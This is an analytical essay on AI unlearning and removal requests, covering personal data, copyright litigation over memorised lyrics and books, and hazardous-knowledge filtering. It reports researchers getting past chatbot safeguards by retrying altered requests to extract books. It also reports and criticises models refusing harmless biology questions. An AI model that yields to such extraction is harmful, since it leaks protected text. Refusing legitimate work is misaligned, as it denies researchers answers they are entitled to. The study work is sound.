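Without the correction, the model would seem to associate Susan with teaching. With it, "dentist" ranks first, so her occupation counts as memorised under the test. The size of the lead "dentist" has over the highest-ranked false answer shows how strong the association is.

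Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people, half of them with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. The facts were occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, each in 11 wordings. These are the results for three of the models, with a strict measure that rewards a model for getting a fact right consistently across the wordings:

| Model | Facts memorised: well-known people | Facts memorised: lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no memorised facts |
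|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Every model had memorised more about the well-known people. Larger models had generally memorised more than the smallest ones, but the share of facts they had memorised levelled off with size while the strength of the connections kept rising. Mistral Small was an exception, having memorised less than the other Mistral model despite having more than three times as many weights. Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates. If so, cleaning the data in advance may help obscure people more than answering their requests one at a time.

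The results depend heavily on what counts as memorised. If one successful wording out of 11 was enough, the smaller Llama model had memorised more than 80% of the facts about well-known people, compared with 38.8% on the strict measure. Staufer points out that the looser measure may be closer to the law, because data that someone can get with reasonable effort counts as accessible. This makes sense for a phone number, since a stalker can try all 11 wordings and needs only one to work.

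The method has limits for handling requests. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the results may not apply to someone who appears on only three web pages. The test also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Anyone can get these from a downloaded model, but outsiders have to reconstruct them for a commercial one, so the developer could run the test most easily.

It would also need changes to find falsehoods. A reviewer could enter the Norwegian man's name in the template for convictions, but "murder" coming first would not be enough evidence. When someone has never committed a crime, every candidate is false and one still has to come first. The reviewer would have to check whether "murder" led by much more for him than it does for other innocent people.

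Even so, a developer could run such a test whenever it receives a forget request. It could use the results to decide which facts to suppress, then repeat the test to check whether the suppression worked. It could also send the person the list of facts the test found, which would answer an access request better than a copy of their account details.

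## Requests that models forget songs, books and articles

In October 2023 eight music publishers sued Anthropic, saying it had trained its chatbot Claude on their song lyrics without permission and that Claude repeated the lyrics to users. The publishers could list 500 songs and supply the full text of each, whereas people who want a chatbot to forget them often can't say exactly what information it holds about them.

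The publishers asked the court for two orders that would apply while the case continued. One would make Anthropic keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics, and the other would stop it from training future models on unauthorised copies. Anthropic agreed to the first. Judge Eumi Lee refused the second in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without it.

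### The lyrics agreement

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep its safeguards on current products and apply consistent ones to new models. Anthropic can change the safeguards as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the safeguards are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing, and Anthropic must respond quickly and investigate. It must then either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't.

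This resembles a takedown notice under section 512, with some important differences:

| | Takedown notice to a host | Notice under the lyrics agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Any copyright owner or agent | The eight publishers |
| What it identifies | A work and the location of a copy | Lyrics that the safeguards fail to block |
| Sworn statement | Authority to act for the owner, under penalty of perjury | None |
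| What the company must do | Remove the copy quickly | Investigate and answer in writing |
| If the company refuses | It risks losing its protection from damages | The publishers can ask the court for a quick decision |
| What a fix affects | One copy | Answers to any user who asks |
| Who else learns of it | The person who uploaded the copy | Nobody |
| Who can object | The uploader, by counter-notice | Nobody |
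| How long the procedure lasts | Indefinitely | Until the lawsuit ends |

The written answer is an improvement on the takedown system. Anthropic can refuse a bad complaint without immediately risking damages, and the publishers learn its position. It also suits a chatbot better than a duty to remove material. If Claude refuses to give a song's lyrics but prints them above the guitar chords, there is no file to delete, and Anthropic has to work out which other requests would get around the same safeguard.

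However, the agreement doesn't define how to measure whether the safeguards have become less effective. The two sides could have agreed on a test, such as asking for each of the 500 songs in ten fixed ways and counting the answers that contain more than a line or two of lyrics. That would take 5,000 questions per model, which is very little for a company the size of Anthropic.

The publishers can also complain about any output that reproduces their lyrics "in whole or in part", which covers a full song but also two lines that a student wants to quote in an essay. Anthropic could reject a complaint about the two lines, but the student has no say and will probably never hear about the complaint.

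Notices could also affect the lawsuit. In March 2025 the court dismissed most of the publishers' claims, in part because they had not shown that Anthropic knew its users were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025). A written notice about a particular song would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that it didn't know. The publishers then amended their complaint, and the court allowed the claim that Anthropic profits from its users' infringement. They had pointed out that Anthropic earns money both when a customer requests lyrics and when Claude supplies them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

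### Why a Munich court called memorised lyrics a copy

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in favor of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. The court held that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models themselves contained unlawful copies of the lyrics to nine German songs (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

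GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were, with web search switched off. ChatGPT returned recognisable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented verses. OpenAI didn't deny that the lyrics had been in its training data, but argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers. To show how easily a user could provoke them, OpenAI wrote a riddle with 13 clues whose answers together made lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because OpenAI had to steer the model word by word, while GEMA's lawyers had only asked for lyrics by title.

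The court then reasoned in four steps:

1. EU law gives authors control over copies in any form, so the technology used to make a copy doesn't matter.
2. A copy must exist physically. The lyrics do, because the weights enable the model to reproduce them. An MP3 file discards part of a recording and still counts as a copy, and some JPEG files scatter a picture's information across the file. Nobody has to identify which weights hold a song.
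3. People must be able to perceive the work, if necessary with a device. A chatbot and a simple question were enough.
4. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. It covers copies that a developer makes while preparing training data. It doesn't cover copies that stay in the finished model, because these serve no further analysis.

The last step could affect far more than nine songs. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. An output filter would not solve this problem, because the copy would remain in the weights.

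The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages to be set in a later proceeding. The order doesn't require OpenAI to delete or retrain a particular model, and the judges pointed out that it could buy a licence instead.

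OpenAI said that current research offered no way to unlearn a particular text. The judges refused a six-month grace period because GEMA had sent a formal warning more than a year earlier, and OpenAI estimated that training a new model took six months. Their refusal was fair for one complaint about nine songs, but a developer that had to retrain every month for a different owner would never catch up. In practice, it would have to license the works or leave them out of the training data from the start.

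The judgment also shows how sensitive a lyrics filter might have to be. One answer was mostly invented but contained four lines from Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", 15 words in German. The court held that these lines were protected in their own right. A filter that looked for 50 matching words would have missed them, and one that blocked every 15-word match would also block many lawful quotations.

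Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and that the first court declined both sides' suggestion to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice may still rule on related questions. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini reproduces news articles. Judges often follow such opinions but don't have to.

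In July 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a music generator, over six pieces of music. The order in LG München I (2026) bars Suno from storing the works in a model's weights in Germany and from copying them for training in the United States. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, then repeated the same prompt until they had a striking example. They used 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA chose its example of "Atemlos" from about 352. GEMA says that other recordings infringed too, but a developer that receives such a complaint should ask how many did, because one close imitation in 352 calls for a different fix than 300 would.

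### Why Getty lost in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped most of its copyright case. It withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It also dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, so on that point Getty got most of what it wanted through a filter.

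The remaining claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because its developers had copied Getty's pictures to make it. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. But it would have to contain a copy, and she found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

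The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting this one. The outcomes conflict, but much of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA could show that a model output lyrics, while Getty mostly argued that a model is an infringing copy because of how its developers made it. An English judge who saw a model reproduce a Getty photograph on request might well agree with the Munich court.

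In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared many times in its training data, and extracted about a hundred near-copies. A model can therefore contain copies of some training pictures but not others, so a court has to look at the particular work.

Getty got permission to appeal (Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*), and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy of the work. If Getty wins, copyright owners in the UK would have a stronger claim than GEMA has in Germany. Even perfect unlearning might not make a model lawful, because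 owners would be objecting to how the developer made it.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Harry Potter is the usual test case for memorised books. In the first version of their study of open-weight models, published in May 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 50%. This test is strict because, to reach that threshold, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5).

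Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel by this measure, while a Llama model of similar size from 2023 had memorised 4.4%. But Llama 3.1 had memorised 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time. The share memorised differed more than 300-fold between the two books, so an author can learn very little about their own book from a single figure for a whole model.

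Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't see these probabilities, and safeguards may block the text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four models the beginning of a book and kept asking them to continue. If a model refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one got through. They then measured how much of the book came out nearly word for word in long passages:

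| Model | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

These are 2025 models, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The table also doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so it may have memorised far more than 4% of the novel. Likewise, an author who tests a chatbot from outside and gets nothing can't tell whether the model never learned the book or a good filter is blocking it.

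### What Anthropic had to destroy

Three writers, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

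Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of their books. A similar conclusion decided the Munich case, but it didn't decide this one, because American law allows copying that is fair use and Alsup considered training on the books highly transformative. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and that the authors didn't claim any had reached users. He wrote that the case would have been different if it had.

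Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees. Alsup gave it preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies it made from those files, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Anthropic doesn't have to destroy or retrain a model, or give up the scans of books it bought. Authors can still sue over what the models produce.

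Under the settlement, Anthropic paid the authors and agreed to destroy files, which a company can locate and delete as easily as a host deletes a video. For most authors, $3,000 is probably worth more than having one novel removed from a model that contains millions of other books, but the settlement offers little to a writer who objects to AI on principle.

### Mickey Mouse and the limits of deletion

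Even if a developer deleted a work at the source, a model might still reproduce it from other people's pictures. The image generator CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse, although it was trained only on Flickr photos with Creative Commons licences. A parent who photographs a child next to Mickey at Disneyland can license the photograph, but not Disney's character.

Bogen and colleagues also note that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of a character such as Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because it can combine things it learned separately. A user can describe a red and blue suit with a web pattern without naming him.

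If Disney sent a developer every frame of every Mickey Mouse film, the developer could delete them all from its training data and retrain, but Mickey would still appear in holiday photographs and in pictures of birthday cakes and Halloween costumes. To find those, the developer would need software that recognises Mickey in any picture. It could also run this software on the model's output, which would take much less computing than retraining and would catch even a Mickey that the model had pieced together. The software would have to distinguish between versions of Mickey, because the earliest, from 1928, has been in the public domain in the US since 2024. Anyone there may draw that version, though not necessarily with the features Disney added later.

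Deletion works better for text. A model is very unlikely to write a whole song word for word if neither the song nor large pieces of it were in the training data, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found with other texts. But a famous song's lyrics also appear in reviews, fan sites and wedding blogs, so the developer would have to search the training data for the lyrics as well as delete the files the publisher sends.

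### The complaint channel in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives all copyright owners a way to submit complaints. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety section.

Signatories promise appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation.

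Companies that sign the code must name a contact for copyright owners and accept electronic complaints, including from organisations such as GEMA. A complaint must be precise, backed by evidence and about a breach of the code's commitments. An owner can complain that a chatbot reproduces a book because its safeguards are inadequate, or that the company's crawler ignored an opt-out, but can't simply demand that a model forget the book. The company must handle complaints diligently, without acting arbitrarily and within a reasonable time. It can ignore those that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat an earlier one from the same owner.

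The code is weaker than the agreement over lyrics. It sets no deadline in days, doesn't require a written explanation of what the company will do, and doesn't give the owner a quick route to a judge, though owners can still sue. It also doesn't require companies to publish how many complaints they receive. But a songwriter with one song can use it, and its promise covers only infringing reproduction, which leaves more room for quotation than the publishers' terms. A developer could easily combine the two by using the code's open channel and sending every complainant the kind of answer that Anthropic owes the publishers.

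### Opting out before training

Owners can avoid some of this trouble by keeping their works out of training. The EU's mining exception doesn't apply when an owner has reserved the right to mine a work, though for online works the reservation must be in a form that machines can read. Under the code, signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, the file where a website lists pages that crawlers should skip. They must also respect paywalls and avoid recognised piracy sites.

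The Munich case shows why a songwriter might opt out and still have their lyrics end up in a model. GEMA had published a reservation on its own website. OpenAI said that its copies of the nine songs came from other sites, none of which had blocked the relevant crawler in robots.txt. GEMA replied that most of these sites had reserved their rights in other ways, and that robots.txt can exclude an address or a folder but not a particular song wherever it appears. GEMA is right about robots.txt, and this is a serious flaw for lyrics, which fans copy onto many sites. Robots.txt works much better for a newspaper that publishes its articles mostly on its own site.

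An opt-out also comes too late for models that have already been trained. GEMA wrote to OpenAI's parent company about its opt-out in December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT launched.

A shared register could help with the first problem. Owners would supply the text of their works, as record labels supply reference files to Content ID, and developers would search their training data for matches before training each new model. The register would need the checks that YouTube lacks, such as expiry dates, because without them someone would eventually register works that are out of copyright, such as Haydn's.

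### Removal at the source or filters

Rights holders have good reasons to want more than a filter. People can usually get around one, as the researchers did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A filter also doesn't remove the value a developer gains from training on a work, even if no user ever sees a line of it. And owners who can insist on removal can charge for permission to keep the work in the model. Without that power, they can only report failing safeguards, which they have to keep testing at their own expense.

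Developers reply that most of the harm to a book's sales comes from the text a model shows users. They can install or correct an output filter in days, let through a quotation or a newly licensed song, and use the same filter for several models. Retraining costs far more, and unlearning may damage the model without fully removing the text. A filter can also block characters like Mickey Mouse, which a model can still draw if some pictures of them were left in its training data.

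For models that already exist and run on the developer's own computers, the developers' case seems stronger, provided that they answer complaints in writing and measure how often the filter fails. The owners' case is stronger for the next model, because a developer can delete pirated and opted-out copies before training with little extra work. The developer can also remove duplicates. The Munich court noted that researchers suspect repetition is a main cause of memorisation, so keeping one copy of a song instead of a thousand might prevent much of it, even where training on the song is lawful.

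Filters don't work for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 70B, because people who download the weights can run them without the filter. Developers of these models have to deal with memorised books before release.

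## Dangerous capabilities and banned topics

Nobody can list the knowledge behind a biological weapon the way the music publishers could list 500 songs for Anthropic, and most of that knowledge is harmless on its own. Requests to make a model forget it name no individual and usually come from the developer itself, a regulator or a government. The people affected, including those a weapon might kill and students with questions about viruses, rarely have any part in the decision.

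### How experts marked out hazardous knowledge

The usual starting point is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. It cost more than $200,000 to make (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024).

Experts began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take and where an AI model might help. For a biological weapon, the steps run from planning the attack to designing, building, testing and releasing the agent. The experts then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

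A public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so WMDP covers related material instead, such as an earlier step in the research, a neighbouring topic or a single component of something dangerous. It also leaves out anything sensitive or subject to US export controls. A model that does badly on the test probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, but one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into something dangerous.

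Some of the team's choices are debatable. WMDP includes questions about viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Doctors use them in gene therapy, but Li and colleagues thought the general public would gain little from wide access to this knowledge. A patient considering gene therapy might disagree, and can at least challenge the team's reasoning because it was published.

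The team also released text for models to forget, along with an early form of representation misdirection, which lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved general ability. Researchers still test new unlearning methods this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores on two small models than representation misdirection achieved. But a model that scores low after unlearning may still contain the knowledge without showing it. A developer can avoid that problem by removing the material from the data before training.

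### Training a model that never read the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter worked in two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology collection. Software then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of these terms. About 92% did not, so they stayed in.
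2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless.

The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training data. In a training set of 500 million documents, that would be about 42 million, although the list of terms came from fewer than 25,000 documents.

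In the last part of training, the list of terms flagged 9.36% of the documents, but the classifier would have removed only 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of what the strong filter removed was harmless. The classifier can also be wrong, but it used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so skipping it would save a developer little money.

The WMDP benchmark had to be corrected before it could measure what knowledge the filtered models lacked. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, when random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

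The filtered models kept their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The tests also covered school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the removed material. The results therefore don't show how much useful virology the models lost, even though virologists are among the people this loss would harm most.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, withstanding more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after initial training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

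Filtering still has a large gap, because a model that never learned a fact can use it if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could be useful for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a specialist database only for trusted users.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to other models, because the models tested were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. The UK government's AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on the 2025 experiments, has since tested filtering on open-weight models that work with proteins. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering removed the intended abilities and spared others, but that further training could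 sometimes restore the removed abilities. Developers have cited filtering as a reason that releasing a model's weights is safe, so they should test how much further training its effects withstand in each kind of model.

### Legitimate questions that models refuse

Most commercial developers also rely on refusals and on classifiers that block risky requests. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both kinds of mistake these safeguards can make. Their team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had 15 experts write 542 prompts in three tiers:

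- 249 prompts concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. A model should refuse these for general users.
- 149 concern research with legitimate uses and a notable potential for misuse. A model should answer these only for verified researchers.
- 144 concern harmless biology, including basic questions about sensitive subjects. A model should answer these for everyone.

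The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the first two tiers. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily protected models, and the harmless questions they refused were mostly close to the dangerous topics.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives newer results, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for another recent model:

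| Model | High-risk requests refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original study | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Beam | about 65% | 97.2% |

In late October, Opus 5.5 refused about 90 of the 144 questions it should have answered. A week later it answered 28 more of them and still refused almost every dangerous request, so many of the earlier refusals had added almost no safety. A change this fast also means that a developer's release-day figures can soon be out of date.

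Even a much lower error rate would block many legitimate questions, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million biology questions are dangerous, and that a safeguard stops 99 of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would block about 20,000 legitimate questions, or roughly 200 for each dangerous one. Preventing one pandemic could be worth far more than the inconvenience to 200 biologists, but only if the requests the safeguard is meant to stop are really dangerous.

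Some questions on banned topics clearly aren't dangerous. In September 2026 the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research a way of removing human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to identify the microbes making them ill. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, according to *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick gave the highest marks to two of the open-weight models. One question isn't enough to show which model is best at biology, but it does show that a refused researcher may turn to a model that runs without the developer's monitoring.

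Anthropic has sometimes chosen to block too much. When it released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the company rewrote the classifier's rules in August 2026, which cut these handovers by about 85%. Passing a question to a weaker model is better than refusing it, since most people still get a usable answer. But if the mix of questions stayed about the same, most of the original blocks were unnecessary by the company's own later standard.

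### Trusted access as a kind of appeal

Computer security has the same problem, because defenders have to find a weakness before they can fix it. Anthropic's general models "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), but security professionals can apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, lists the levels as Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and explains that applicants have to show who they are and what they do. Users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

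OpenAI has a comparable arrangement in biology, offering US government partners and vetted developers access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

These schemes resemble an appeal because a person whom the model has refused can get a different result. But an applicant for trusted access argues that they are trustworthy, rather than that the decision was wrong, as someone filing a counter-notice would. If Anthropic approved Quick's laboratory, a student with the same question would still get a refusal. Students, independent researchers and people at small clinics abroad may have no employer to vouch for them.

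Verification makes sense for BioTIER's middle tier, where the answer should depend on who is asking. Nobody should need to prove their identity to ask a harmless question, so developers shouldn't treat trusted access as a substitute for fixing mistaken refusals.

Checking someone's credentials doesn't establish what they intend to do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Some monitoring after approval therefore seems justified, although it may deter companies that handle confidential security flaws.

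How long a decision takes matters as much as who makes it. Google generally has a month to answer a European delisting request, but a company under attack may need help the same day. Organisations can apply before an emergency, though small ones often won't think to. A developer could commit to answering applications by a fixed deadline and offer temporary, closely monitored access in urgent cases.

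### When a state decides what a model may say

Governments can also restrict dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration banned exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks over cybersecurity concerns, according to ERP Today. When it lifted the ban, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. That order limited who could use a model, but a state can also require a developer to change what the model says.

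China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, prohibit services offered to the public there from generating content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity, as well as more widely banned material such as child pornography. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must promptly stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities.

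The banned categories are broad, so a provider unsure whether an answer about a protest is illegal has a strong reason to withhold it, just as a platform facing fines has a reason to remove a post that might be illegal.

Counting refusals is not enough to measure the effect, because a Chinese model might refuse many political questions out of general caution, and American models refuse political requests too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) cites growing evidence that most commercial models censor themselves in some way.

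*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a comparison that allows for general caution. It uses 58 pairs of harmful prompts, one political and one not, matched for severity across the whole set, and compares four Chinese models with four American ones:

political gap = (Chinese refusals: political − other) − (American refusals: political − other)

Suppose the Chinese models refuse 60% of the political prompts and 50% of the others, while the American models refuse 45% and 50%. The differences are 10 and −5 percentage points, so the gap between them is 15 points. If the Chinese models were just more cautious about everything, the two differences would be similar and the gap would be close to zero.

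Eight models is a small number for such a test. There are 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four, and the test counts how many of these would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. To meet the usual 5% standard, the real gap has to be among the three largest, and one unusual model could prevent that. Even a clear result would not show how much of the difference between the countries' models came from the 2023 rules and how much from the training data.

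*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* rewrites political prompts to remove the politics. If a model refuses fewer of the rewritten prompts, it may have been refusing the originals because of the politics rather than the harm. But removing the politics also makes some requests less harmful. For example, a request to smear a named dissident is worse than a request for an insult aimed at nobody in particular.

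Both approaches depend on refusals, so they would miss censorship done by removing material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, it could remove knowledge of a banned book or a massacre as well as knowledge of a laboratory technique. Asked about the massacre, a model that had never read about it might not know the answer or might make one up, but it would have no knowledge to withhold. People who downloaded the weights would have trouble putting that knowledge back. Several developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but when the 2025 study appeared, none had explained exactly what they removed or how much.

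### Whether developers should publish their reasons

Someone who asks a developer to remove a dangerous topic from a model usually has no special knowledge of the facts, unlike someone who asks Google to delist a page about themselves. Each request may also look reasonable on its own, but a developer that removed one pathogen after another on request could remove much of virology without deciding that this was a good idea.

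A published threat assessment is a better basis for such decisions. It would explain who might cause harm, which step they currently can't complete, whether the model helps with it more than a library does, and what legitimate users would lose. Quick's question about patients' samples would probably pass easily. A government that wanted a model to forget a protest would have to explain how knowing about it could lead to mass casualties. It might still impose the ban, but people could see that the reason was political.

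The assessment also has to be updated as models improve. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall help with virology-related laboratory work, though there were signs of help with some steps. Anthropic found in tests that the much newer Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". As Constantin notes, the company also cites a public 2026 US intelligence assessment of state weapons programmes. Such programmes already employ experts, so this is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a chatbot.

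There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a complete list of the most dangerous facts would show attackers what to study. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out, even though they worked only with fairly harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge. Marshall and colleagues found one high-risk topic on which most of the 52 models answered every question, and they withheld its name. Naming it would have helped developers fix the gap but also shown everyone else where to look.

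However, they published their three tiers, the number of prompts in each and how often every model made each kind of mistake. They withheld the most sensitive details but offer the full test to developers. A developer could do something similar by publishing the categories it removes and the share of harmless questions it refuses, and showing the exact material only to a qualified outside reviewer. A government that orders a removal could meet the same standard, but it probably won't if its aim is to hide a protest.

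## Which removal practices carry over to models

Search engines and platforms have already tried most of the procedures an AI developer needs, such as checking who is asking, reviewing requests and hearing appeals. Some would work for a model with little change. Others rely on something a model doesn't have, either a page that stays online or a publisher who might object.

### Hiding a fact about a person without hiding the event

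European delisting hid Costeja's auction notices only from searches for his name. In the Stockholm case about Google's notices to publishers, the court reasoned that delisting barely affects free expression because the website remains intact (Edvardsen, *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*).

A developer can approximate search delisting with a filter, which could stop a chatbot from mentioning the auction when someone asks about Costeja but still let it explain Spanish debt auctions. Retraining the model without the newspaper's pages is less selective, because it removes them for every question and leaves the chatbot no other copy to consult unless it can search the web.

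The filter can't rely on finding a name in the question, though. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman et al., 2023) points out that people hold conversations with chatbots rather than typing queries into a search box. A user can ask who Susan is and then, without repeating her name, ask "Where does she live?" A user can also start from the fact and ask which dentists in a town have gone bankrupt. A chatbot might answer that with a list of people, whereas Google would return pages to read.

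The developer should check whether the answer connects the person with the fact, however the user phrased the question. This check is broader than Google's rule but far narrower than OpenAI's block on the name David Mayer. The same approach suits songs and books, where a filter can withhold the text but let the model discuss the work. It doesn't suit dangerous capabilities, because they have no name to attach the limit to.

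### What a requester should have to show

Google asks for an identity document from everyone who requests a European delisting. But the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) allows AI developers to ask for proof of identity only if they reasonably doubt that the data belongs to the requester. The CNIL also recommends that developers tell people in advance what would distinguish them from others with the same name, such as a photograph or a username.

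Requests to hide a home address seem to need little checking, since a false one does little harm. A request to hide a conviction deserves more checking. So does a claim to own a song, because a filter that blocks the song affects every user.

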